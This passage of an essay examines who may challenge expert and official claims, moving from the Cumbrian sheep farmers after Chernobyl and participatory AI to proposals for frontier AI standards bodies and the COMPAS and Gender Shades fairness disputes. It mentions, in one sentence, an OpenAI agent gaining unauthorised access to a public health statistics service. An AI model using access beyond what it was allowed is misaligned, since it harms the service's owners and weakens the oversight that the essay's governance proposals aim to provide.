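Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex, where officials had been secretive about a serious fire in 1957. Scientists replied that the mixture of isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. Fresh fallout contained about twice as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while the ratio in Sellafield's older material was about ten to one, because caesium-134 decays faster. Scientists later admitted that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other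 sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were partly right, and they had reached their view mainly by judging the officials on their record.

Collins and Evans reinterpret the case, arguing that the farmers were experts without credentials. The farmers had decades of experience with sheep on mildly radioactive grassland and in some respects knew more about the subject than the ministry's scientists. On this reading, the scientists should have learned from the farmers, as the researchers in Brazil learned from the fishers. If the scientists were unwilling, someone who could talk to both groups, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself, could have presented the farmers' case.

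That describes the bentonite experiment well. Something like it also developed over the years, according to Nisbet, who co-wrote a report on one of the later consultations. Farmers helped to monitor their sheep and discussed the readings, and they came to trust a local research institute whose scientists were open about uncertainty. This made the controls easier to live with, but they ended only after the Food Standards Agency stopped relying on the fixed limit and estimated the doses that people who ate the lamb would actually receive. The average dose was below 0.09 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1.

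### A say for people who may know nothing

Collins and Evans's rereading leaves out part of the farmers' complaint. Some farmers followed official advice to hold on to their lambs and then lost compensation because they had not sold in time. They would have had a grievance even if they had known nothing useful, because other people's mistake cost them money. The grievance rests on what political theorists call the all-affected principle, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Collins and Evans do not deny this principle, but they would place it in the political phase of a decision.

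In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that people who ignore what someone knows can wrong that person as well as lose information. She calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Suppose facial recognition software wrongly matches a Black man to a video of a robbery, and he tells the police he was at work. The officers commit testimonial injustice if they do not check his story but would have checked a white suspect's. If they would have ignored anyone the software matched, their fault is trusting the software too much, and training them out of racial prejudice would not fix it.

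Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts for it. The concepts are missing because people with that experience have had little influence on how everyone else talks. Fricker's main example is sexual harassment before it had a name.

Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a tool to score families for risk when someone reports possible child maltreatment to a hotline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines 22 documents about three public AI systems, including this one. Earlier research with affected families had recorded the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. The county's documents discuss accuracy, data ownership and racial disparities, but Pandey and Saxena could not find this objection in them, even as something the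 county had considered and rejected.

The families could state their objection clearly, but the county gave them nowhere to raise it, so this is not quite Fricker's case. A parent who has never heard of the score would be a better example. She might notice that the caseworker arrived already suspicious, but she would not know what to complain about.

Fricker's argument supports giving people the credibility they deserve, which does not always mean believing them. The parents who blamed a vaccine for their child's autism had a great deal at stake, and doctors owed them an answer but did not wrong them by disagreeing.

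### Participation in AI

Advocates of participation in AI use both arguments. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviews 56 guidance documents from 29 public and non-profit organisations. Twenty-six of the organisations wanted participation to rebalance power over decisions, 26 wanted it to improve developers' understanding of the setting in which a system would work, and 22 wanted it to help anticipate risks. The World Health Organization says that patients and communities should be able "to participate in the design of technologies and rules". The research institute Data & Society says that people "trust processes they understand and influence".

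In practice, hearing those who bear the harm usually means participatory design, in which people who will use a system or be subject to it help decide what it does. A less common method is an affected-community audit, in which these people gather their own evidence about how a system treats them. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) collects 131 participatory AI projects and classes only six as participatory audits. Participants helped define the problem in 85 projects but helped train the model in only 16. The collection comes mainly from English and German web sources and leaves out projects where participants had no documented way to influence decisions, so it cannot show how common participation is.

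Commercial practice looks quite different from the guidance. Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 32% said their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. 28% said their system affected the general public, and 4% had involved the public. Companies mostly consulted the people who would use the product, often by letting them try a prototype after the main decisions had been made. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its users or the other people it would affect.

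The survey recruited mainly through an online platform for research participants, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The reasons people gave are easier to believe because they are unflattering. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about bad publicity. 11% of those surveyed said they involved outsiders to give affected people some control, though this is one of the two most common reasons in the guidance.

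### Who authorised the representative?

A company or agency that wants to consult affected people has to decide who can speak for them. Allegheny County wrote that community engagement had been a priority and reported six meetings about the tool. The participants it named included its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no sign in the documents that families whose data the tool uses had taken part.

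Pandey and Saxena cite research which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often the county took up a report. Caseworkers cut this to 9% by using their own judgement, so the county had good reason to ask them how well the tool works. But caseworkers could not accept the tool on behalf of the families, some of whom may regard them as the threat.

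AIDS activists also faced questions about whom they represented. A prominent gay researcher asked Epstein what right the activists had to represent the gay community when he belonged to it too. One former activist said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." In the ChatGPT dispute, Common Sense Media speaks up for teenagers and OpenAI says it consulted them, but teenagers chose neither organization to represent them.

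How much this matters depends on the claim. The farmers did not need a mandate to warn about fenced sheep, because the warning would have been just as true coming from anyone else. People do need one to claim that patients want faster access to drugs, or that a neighbourhood accepts surveillance cameras, because those are claims about other people's wishes. Elections can help provide that mandate. The AIDS trials committees eventually took elected activists from a group that the NIH required to represent every community affected by HIV, though gay men still played the leading part in treatment activism.

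### Participation that changes nothing

A genuine representative can still have no effect. Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without asking the public or the city council. By 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups was fighting it. At a council meeting that September, the activist Tawana Petty said that the city was using the technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. One councilmember said he voted in favour because victims of crime want every tool that could bring justice. In Pandey and Saxena's view, this turned a charge of racial injustice into one preference among several, which the others could then outweigh.

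If that is right, the council listened to Petty but did not answer her, and so denied her standing. But the evidence is a radio station's report of the meeting, and councilmembers may have said more than it quoted. They could also have answered her in full and still voted the same way.

Pandey and Saxena explain such failures with what they call the legibility trap. Agencies have to document participation, so they record what fits their forms, such as attendance, the number of meetings and comments sorted by theme. A demand that the system should not exist doesn't fit those forms well. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients and advocates, for example, opposed the city's fraud-detection algorithm altogether. An agency can record such an objection as feedback and continue with the system.

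Pandey and Saxena's most hopeful case is Oakland, California, where the city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena say that Oakland does not refute their theory, because the trap has merely moved from consultation to compliance. A theory that can explain away its best counterexample so easily is hard to test. The simpler conclusion is that legal powers help, but people need staff and information to use them.

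Other proposals try to change when participation happens or how it is recorded. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that participation tends to be tokenistic once a city has settled a system's objectives and data, and proposes starting participation when the city commissions or buys the system. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that records what participants contributed and what influence those contributions had. Pandey and Saxena's theory predicts that even a very good ledger would miss the objections that matter most. A trial could test this by entering a demand to cancel a project in the ledger and seeing whether anyone had to respond.

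Neither proposal gives affected people the leverage that the AIDS activists had. Researchers could not run a drug trial without patients, and patients could refuse to enrol or ignore its rules. A family in Allegheny County cannot withdraw from the hotline's database, and the tool works without the family's cooperation. Where affected people have nothing that the developer or agency needs, a law probably has to provide the pressure.

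### Harm that has not happened yet

The farmers and the AIDS patients described what had already happened to them. Nobody has lived through an AI-assisted pandemic or lost control of a highly capable AI system, so nobody can describe either from experience.

Related experience can still help. The farmers' warning about the fences was a forecast based on long experience with sheep. Nurses who worked through COVID-19 know how hospitals fail under pressure, and that knowledge will be useful whatever the origin of the next pathogen. People can also judge the institutions offering reassurance. Wynne lists the questions the farmers were in effect asking, such as whether earlier predictions had come true, whether the experts admitted mistakes and who employed them. Outsiders can ask an AI company all of these questions before anything goes wrong. The answers will be more useful for deciding whether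 to trust the company than for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

In a statement that Kallina and colleagues quote, Amnesty International concedes that nobody can predict every harm from new technology, but says there is "extensive evidence that marginalised communities are most likely to suffer the consequences". This is a good reason to consult those communities early about policing or welfare systems, where new tools are likely to repeat past patterns of harm. The argument is less helpful for deciding whom to consult about human extinction, because extinction would kill everyone.

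For a danger of that kind, the all-affected principle gives everyone a claim to be heard, including people not yet born, so it cannot identify one group that deserves to be heard first. The problem of representation also becomes much worse, because safety researchers, companies and governments can all say they speak for humanity, though humanity has not authorised any of them.

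## The case for judgement by independent public bodies

An elected government has a better claim to speak for the public than a company or a research community does, because voters can remove it. People who start from this view want a public body to hear challenges from anyone, whether or not they have expertise or have been harmed. The body would announce its rules in advance and give reasons for its answers.

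American regulators already let anyone contest most proposed rules. Before adopting a rule, an agency usually publishes a draft and invites public comments. It must respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Commenters don't need a degree or an injury, so in effect standing depends on the objection rather than on who sent it. The parties are still less equal than this suggests, because a chemical company can hire toxicologists to write two hundred pages and a parent usually can't.

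### How scientific advisers gain authority

An agency that has to answer objections about pollution or pesticides needs scientists to advise it. Sheila Jasanoff, who studied these advisers in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), used the term "regulatory science" for the work of estimating a danger so that an agency can act on it. Unlike university researchers, who can pick problems that look solvable and publish when they are ready, these scientists answer a question set by an official or a court, by a deadline, often with data from the company whose product is under suspicion. They also disagree about methods. For example, feeding rats large doses of a pesticide doesn't directly show the danger to a child who eats apples, so someone has to estimate it, and how cautious to make that estimate is partly a policy choice.

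Jasanoff found that scientific advisers gained authority by negotiating the line between science and policy with the agency, rather than by staying on the scientific side of an existing line. This is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, except that both sides did it together. One of her more successful cases is the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which advises the US Environmental Protection Agency. Agency staff summarised the research on a pollutant, and the committee criticised their drafts until it was satisfied, then wrote a letter closing the review. Staff also wrote a paper on what the research implied for a legal limit, and the head of the agency chose the number. The agency could then tell its opponents that independent scientists had approved the evidence, and the scientists could say they had not made policy.

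The same agency fared worse with Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1985 it proposed a ban because the chemical had caused tumours in animals. Its pesticide advisers judged the studies too poor to support a risk estimate, so the agency dropped the ban and asked the manufacturer for new tests. By early 1989 interim results again pointed to tumours. An environmental group's report on Alar then reached national television, many shoppers stopped buying apples, and the manufacturer stopped selling the chemical for use on food. The advisers may well have been right about the studies, but evidence too weak for a journal can still justify caution. An agency needs what Jasanoff calls "serviceable truth", knowledge that survives scientific criticism and supports a decision without making the people at risk wait for certainty.

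Testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) closely resembles regulatory science. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that it has no settled methods. Models reach the top of a benchmark, after which their scores no longer differ enough to compare them, and developers change a system between one measurement and the next. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, add that it is unclear what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should do it. On Jasanoff's account, a public body could set a pass mark before these disagreements end, but it would have to admit that the mark is partly a policy choice.

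### Trust in different countries

In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Jasanoff compared how the United States, Britain and Germany dealt with biotechnology. She argued that each country has its own civic epistemology, the established ways its people test claims before acting on them together. Americans tend to trust evidence that has survived open attack by opponents, often in court, and they like numbers. The British have put more weight on the judgement of experienced people with a record of public service. Germans look for agreement within a committee that includes the relevant groups.

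These are rough types, and habits change. British trust in official reassurance suffered badly in 1996, when ministers who had insisted that beef was safe announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness. The comparison is still a reason to doubt that one country's AI regulator could settle safety claims for everybody. Writers at the Council on Foreign Relations expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an American body that industry pays for. If Jasanoff is right, changing who pays would remove only part of that resistance.

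Around 2000, the political scientist David Guston described a more permanent arrangement, the boundary organisation. It works between science and politics, employs people from both, and answers to both. In Guston's view, this makes it stable because either side can object when it leans towards the other.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a good example for AI because vehicle manufacturers provide about half of its core budget and the Environmental Protection Agency provides the other half. In the 1990s industry groups and some politicians attacked a Harvard study that had linked fine particles in the air to early death, and demanded the underlying data, which included confidential health records. The institute had an independent team reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the result. Manufacturers would have found that reanalysis harder to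 dismiss than one the agency had paid for alone.

A public body that answers to both political parties can still lose its funding. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, set out options instead of recommendations so that both parties could use its reports. Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

### AI safety on whose terms?

*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) applied a version of this argument to AI. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had been acting head of the White House science office. At the time, AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical research agenda could not answer the most important questions. They called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies an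 AI system together with the people and institutions around it. They argued that no group of experts should decide alone which risks count or whose values a safe system should follow.

That conclusion rules out leaving the choice to engineers, but it doesn't settle who should make it. Nelson had been more specific in government, where she led work on the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Wang notes that the Blueprint called for independent institutions to audit AI companies. Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford in November 2023, which Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes as an attempt to get AI safety and AI ethics researchers talking. An account by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society says community advocacy groups are notably absent from much work on AI safety, but doesn't specify what part they should play.

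By July 2026 people with very different careers were making a similar case. Nguyen was once the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the US standards institute. With Duffy, they warn in their Council on Foreign Relations article that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear. Such a body would not examine people's worries about jobs, privacy and inequality.

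### What would make a decision legitimate

A decision about an AI system is legitimate here if people who disagree with it still have reason to accept the deciding body's authority to make it. Independence from developers is the most obvious requirement. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the crisis badly damaged trust in the ratings. The Council on Foreign Relations writers would therefore bar AI companies from funding the work of defining "safe" and "tested", but would let them pay for shared testing equipment.

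The body would also have to publish its reasons, including the tests, the pass marks and the remaining doubts, because critics have nothing to argue with if they are told only that a model passed. Some findings will be too dangerous to release in full, but a body can usually explain how it weighed a result without revealing the dangerous details.

Both the developer and its critics need a right of reply. OpenAI complained that testers of ChatGPT started before the accounts had finished linking. An evaluator should hear that kind of complaint before publishing. The testers should then be able to answer it, and someone other than OpenAI should decide who is right.

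There also has to be a way to reopen decisions. Some will be wrong, as the official forecast about the Cumbrian sheep was, and others will go out of date, because an AI developer can alter a model a week after it passes a test. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that a court promptly review any emergency order and that the whole scheme expire after nine years unless Congress renews it.

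A body could meet all of these requirements and still get the science wrong. The argument for them is that people who notice the mistake would have a place to contest it.

### A financial regulator as the model for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI that is a good test of these requirements. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

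Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants a testing body whose board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish models for others to download and adapt. He does not say how many seats each group would get. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and salaries high enough to attract good researchers. The body would test AI models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception.

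At first, companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could submit a model the day before launch and still comply. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies.

The idea quickly won support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. The same preference may explain some of the enthusiasm elsewhere in the industry.

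Other developers had wanted more government involvement. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) recounts that in June OpenAI had proposed strengthening the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

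Critics objected both to the voluntary start and to using FINRA as the model. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs research at the safety organisation LawZero, told Kahn that he understood the pragmatic case but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. FINRA has a mixed record. A former head of enforcement there said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it is not neutral, but it used public records that anyone can check.

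The plan changed in September. According to a report relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies now intend to set up the body themselves, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has explained what it could do to a company that ignored it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

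The July version only partly meets the requirements. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry ones, a safeguard Hassabis does not mention. He wants companies to publish technical details of their models, but does not propose that the body publish its own findings. The companies would help design the early tests, and no one outside the industry gets a comparable chance to object. His plan is strongest on reopening decisions, since the body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and work with companies on dangerous faults that appear after release. But a teacher or an outside researcher who found such a fault would have no way to make the body look at it.

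The September version is further from the requirements than FINRA is. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, usually after inviting public comment, and a broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Without a body like the SEC above them, the companies are copying the part of FINRA that its critics trust least.

Hassabis could answer that an imperfect body is better than none, which is a reasonable position while tests remain voluntary and unequal. However, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-society group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can find faults but cannot change what companies do unless somebody requires the companies to fix them.

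### Capture, staff and speed

A government body might not do any better, because regulators can come to serve the industry they regulate, which economists call capture. Giving the public a seat on the board does not prevent this. The Council on Foreign Relations writers describe "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board slowly changes its priorities. Politicians can also capture a body by choosing who runs it.

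Publishing reasons and records partly answers the objection about capture. SLCG could accuse FINRA of leniency because client complaints and disciplinary histories were public. Capture is much harder to prove when a private body doesn't publish its test results, so the objection applies at least as strongly to the companies' plan.

The staffing objection is harder to answer, because a rule against hiring from developers protects a public body from capture but also excludes many of the best candidates. Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one. The Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and Kahn reports a belief that the centre had lost influence in fights between government departments.

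Governments can hire capable people when they decide to. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) says that the government AI safety institutes have their own technical expertise. A public body could also hire former employees of AI developers, on condition that they sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their old employer. Musk proposes instead that competing companies test each other's models. Rivals would have the skill and some motive to find faults, but they would also share an interest in keeping the pass mark low.

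The procedures that make a decision legitimate are slow. Inviting comments and hearing appeals takes months, and by then a developer may have released another model. Australia's government took about five months to respond to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a public health statistics service. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the response was a plan for a regulator, which the government still has to build. Private arrangements have not been especially fast so far either. In July Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he hoped to have the watchdog he proposed working before the end of the year, but by late September the companies' target had moved into 2027.

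A public body can act quickly if it treats early decisions as provisional, for instance by holding back a release while it hears objections. The pace of AI development then matters less, because the model isn't released until it has been tested. But the delay means that the developer loses sales and that people who would have benefited from the model go without it for a while. In Collins and Evans's terms, deciding how long a delay is acceptable belongs to the political phase, so a legislature should set the limit before the body starts work.

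## Can outsiders prove harm without the developer's data? Disputes over algorithmic fairness

The Cumbrian farmers could observe their own sheep, but people who suspect an algorithm of treating them unfairly usually can't see how it works or what it decided about anyone else, because the developer or its customer keeps the records. Journalists, academics and welfare recipients have challenged such systems anyway. Developers have responded with their own evidence and have often questioned whether the challengers understood what they were testing.

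### COMPAS and the journalists

COMPAS is a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. American courts and jails use such scores when deciding, for example, whether to release someone before trial. In May 2016, *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, kept its exact calculations secret. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's journalists tested the scores instead. Florida has strong open-records laws, and the Broward County sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists kept the people assessed before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years.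 They found errors in just under 4% of a sample of 400 matches. They counted any score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labelled medium or high, as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

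ProPublica based its case on the two middle rows. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score.

Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, published a 37-page critique of ProPublica's analysis. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* says the journalists chose statistics that ignored the different base rates, meaning the share of each group who go on to have a new arrest. Northpointe considered COMPAS fair because a higher-risk score meant about the same chance of arrest whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica agreed that the chance was about the same, at roughly 60% for both groups.

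Three criminal-justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, then sided with the company, though they said they were not endorsing its product. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* reanalysed ProPublica's data and found no racial bias. When the researchers paired a defendant who had a new arrest with one who did not, the one with the arrest had the higher score about 70% of the time for Black defendants and 69% for white defendants. Among people rated high risk, 75% of Black and 73% of white defendants had a new arrest.

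They also attacked the journalists' competence, accusing them of carelessness, putting the word "study" in quotation marks, and suggesting that they could have avoided their mistakes by asking a criminologist. They concluded that the journalists were "better equipped to report the research news, rather than to make the research news". This is boundary-work of the sort Gieryn found in Edinburgh, because it treats journalism as a respectable job but places it outside research.

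Some of the criticism was fair. ProPublica had based its conclusion that a high score meant something different for Black and white defendants on a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a sample of more than 10,000 people. Flores and colleagues also pointed out that Northpointe had not designed these scales for people awaiting trial. But Broward County was using them for that group, and ProPublica tested the tool as the county used it.

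Flores and colleagues also objected to ProPublica's cut-off, but this objection did less to weaken ProPublica's finding. They said ProPublica should also have tried counting only scores of 8 to 10 as predictions of a new arrest. When they did this themselves, the share of people wrongly rated high risk fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between the two rates grew from about two to nearly three.

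The remark about research news is odd, because the journalists had done the research themselves. They obtained, matched and published the data that their critics downloaded. A 2013 review of 19 American risk tools had found that usually only one or two studies had checked a tool's accuracy, and that the tool's own developers had often run those studies. Sarah Desmarais, who co-wrote the review, told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of American studies on racial bias in such scores. Lowenkamp worked for the government office that had developed a similar risk tool for the federal courts. His job gave him experience and possibly a stake in the dispute, but neither changes the percentages.

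ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers the company point by point and concedes one error, overlapping time periods for 4 of 10,985 defendants, which made no difference to the results. Three years later, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a larger mistake. The journalists had kept too many reoffenders in their two-year data, which made the rates of new arrest in both groups look too high. The false positive rates of 45% and 23% hardly moved, because ProPublica had calculated them only from people with no new arrest. Flores and colleagues had worked from the same files and did not mention the problem. Barenstein could find it because ProPublica had put its data online. Northpointe had not published its formula.

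### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

By then the two sides mostly agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which numbers measured fairness. Hamilton's (2019) study of the dispute's rhetoric lists the choice of which error to count as one of the parties' strategies. Meanwhile, researchers had proved that no tool could have satisfied both sides.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the shorter proof. It rests on one equation:

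$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who are arrested again. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated higher risk who are arrested again, and Northpointe wanted this to be equal across groups. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people arrested again whom the tool had rated low risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people not arrested again whom the tool had rated higher risk. ProPublica wanted FPR and FNR to be equal across groups.

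The equation follows from counting people. Among 1,000 defendants with a base rate of 0.5, 500 will have a new arrest. A tool with an FNR of 0.35 correctly flags 65% of them, or 325 people. If the tool's PPV is 0.6, only 60% of its flags are correct, so it also wrongly flags about 217 of the 500 people with no new arrest, a false positive rate of about 43%.

In another group of 1,000 defendants, with a base rate of 0.4 and the same PPV and FNR, the tool correctly flags 260 of the 400 people who will have a new arrest. It also wrongly flags about 173 of the other 600, a false positive rate of about 29%. The tool is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's measure and catches the same share of the people who will be rearrested. But people who will not be rearrested are about one and a half times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate.

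A tool with the same PPV in both groups therefore can't also have the same false positive and false negative rates, unless the base rates are equal or it never flags anyone wrongly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a label. They asked for three things:

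- Among people given a 30% risk, about 30% in each group should turn out to reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups.

Risk scores can meet all three fairness conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. They can come close to meeting all three only if one of those two cases nearly holds. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so a judge who estimates risk by instinct faces the same limit.

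Even a well-made tool would have had unequal error rates in Broward County, so the gap ProPublica found in false positive rates did not show that Northpointe had written a bad formula or used race in it. Equal predictive value made COMPAS fair in one sense but ruled out another, so Northpointe could no longer say that it made COMPAS fair in general. The equation does not determine the size of the gap, which was 14 percentage points in the worked example and about 21 in Broward County, where the false negative rates also differed.

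Someone still has to choose which equality to give up. Chouldechova calculated the effect of lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants while keeping the predictive values equal. COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who are later arrested again, up from 28%. The alternative is a different cut-off for each race, which she thinks may be preferable in some cases. Many people would object to a judge treating two defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

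The right choice also depends on what happens to people with high scores. If a higher-risk rating added a year to a sentence, then at Broward's error rates Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 11 weeks more on average than their white counterparts. If the rating led to drug treatment instead, a false positive might do little harm and could even help. A statistician can calculate the 11 weeks but has no special authority to say how many missed crimes would justify them. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend any of the measures. In Collins and Evans's terms, both papers complete the technical phase and leave the rest to the political phase.

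The technical phase also had a gap, because all these figures count arrests rather than crimes committed. American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the statistics Chouldechova cites, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended without getting caught. If police catch Black offenders more often than white ones, the base rates differ partly because of policing, which affects everything calculated from them. Northpointe's formula would not help with this problem, but people who live in heavily policed neighbourhoods might, since they know where the police go and whom they stop.

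### Gender Shades and Amazon

ProPublica needed a sheriff's records, but some systems are easier to test because the developer sells access to anyone and the tester already knows the right answers. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. Companies sold these programs online to software developers, so the researchers could send in photographs as any customer would. This kind of testing sometimes risks breaking a company's terms of service.

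Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people (80% in one, 86% in another), so a program could score well overall while failing badly on dark-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified their skin types. The researchers then used the portraits to test programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. The error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

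Gebru, one of the auditors, worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the companies under audit. A strict independence rule would have excluded her. Her employment mattered little here, because anyone who doubted the result could download politicians' portraits and repeat the test.

The researchers sent their findings to the companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table shows the gap between each program's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

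| Company | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies in the original study had released new versions, IBM within 66 days and the others in just over six months. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced their new versions, so the study probably hastened the improvement. The size of its effect is hard to estimate because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017. The companies might also have tuned their programs to posed official portraits, in which case the gains would be smaller on other photographs.

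Even a simple test left room to disagree about which answers to count. IBM reported that its new version misclassified 3.46% of darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence, and the researchers counted all of them. Both numbers can be correct, but a customer who ignores the confidence score will see an error rate close to the higher one.

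Amazon objected much more strongly than the others. Its program, Rekognition, had misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men, and Amazon was promoting it to police forces. Matt Wood, an executive at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, replied in its *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He wrote that the researchers had confused facial analysis, which describes a face, with facial recognition, which matches it to other photographs. The think tank ITIF supported him, and its *Note to Press* (2019) says virtually all coverage of the audit made the same mistake.

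Wood is right that guessing a person's sex and matching faces are different tasks. A program can be bad at the first and still good at the second, which is what police use when searching for a suspect. His argument therefore weakens any conclusion about policing drawn from the audit, but it doesn't change the errors the audit found in how Rekognition guesses sex.

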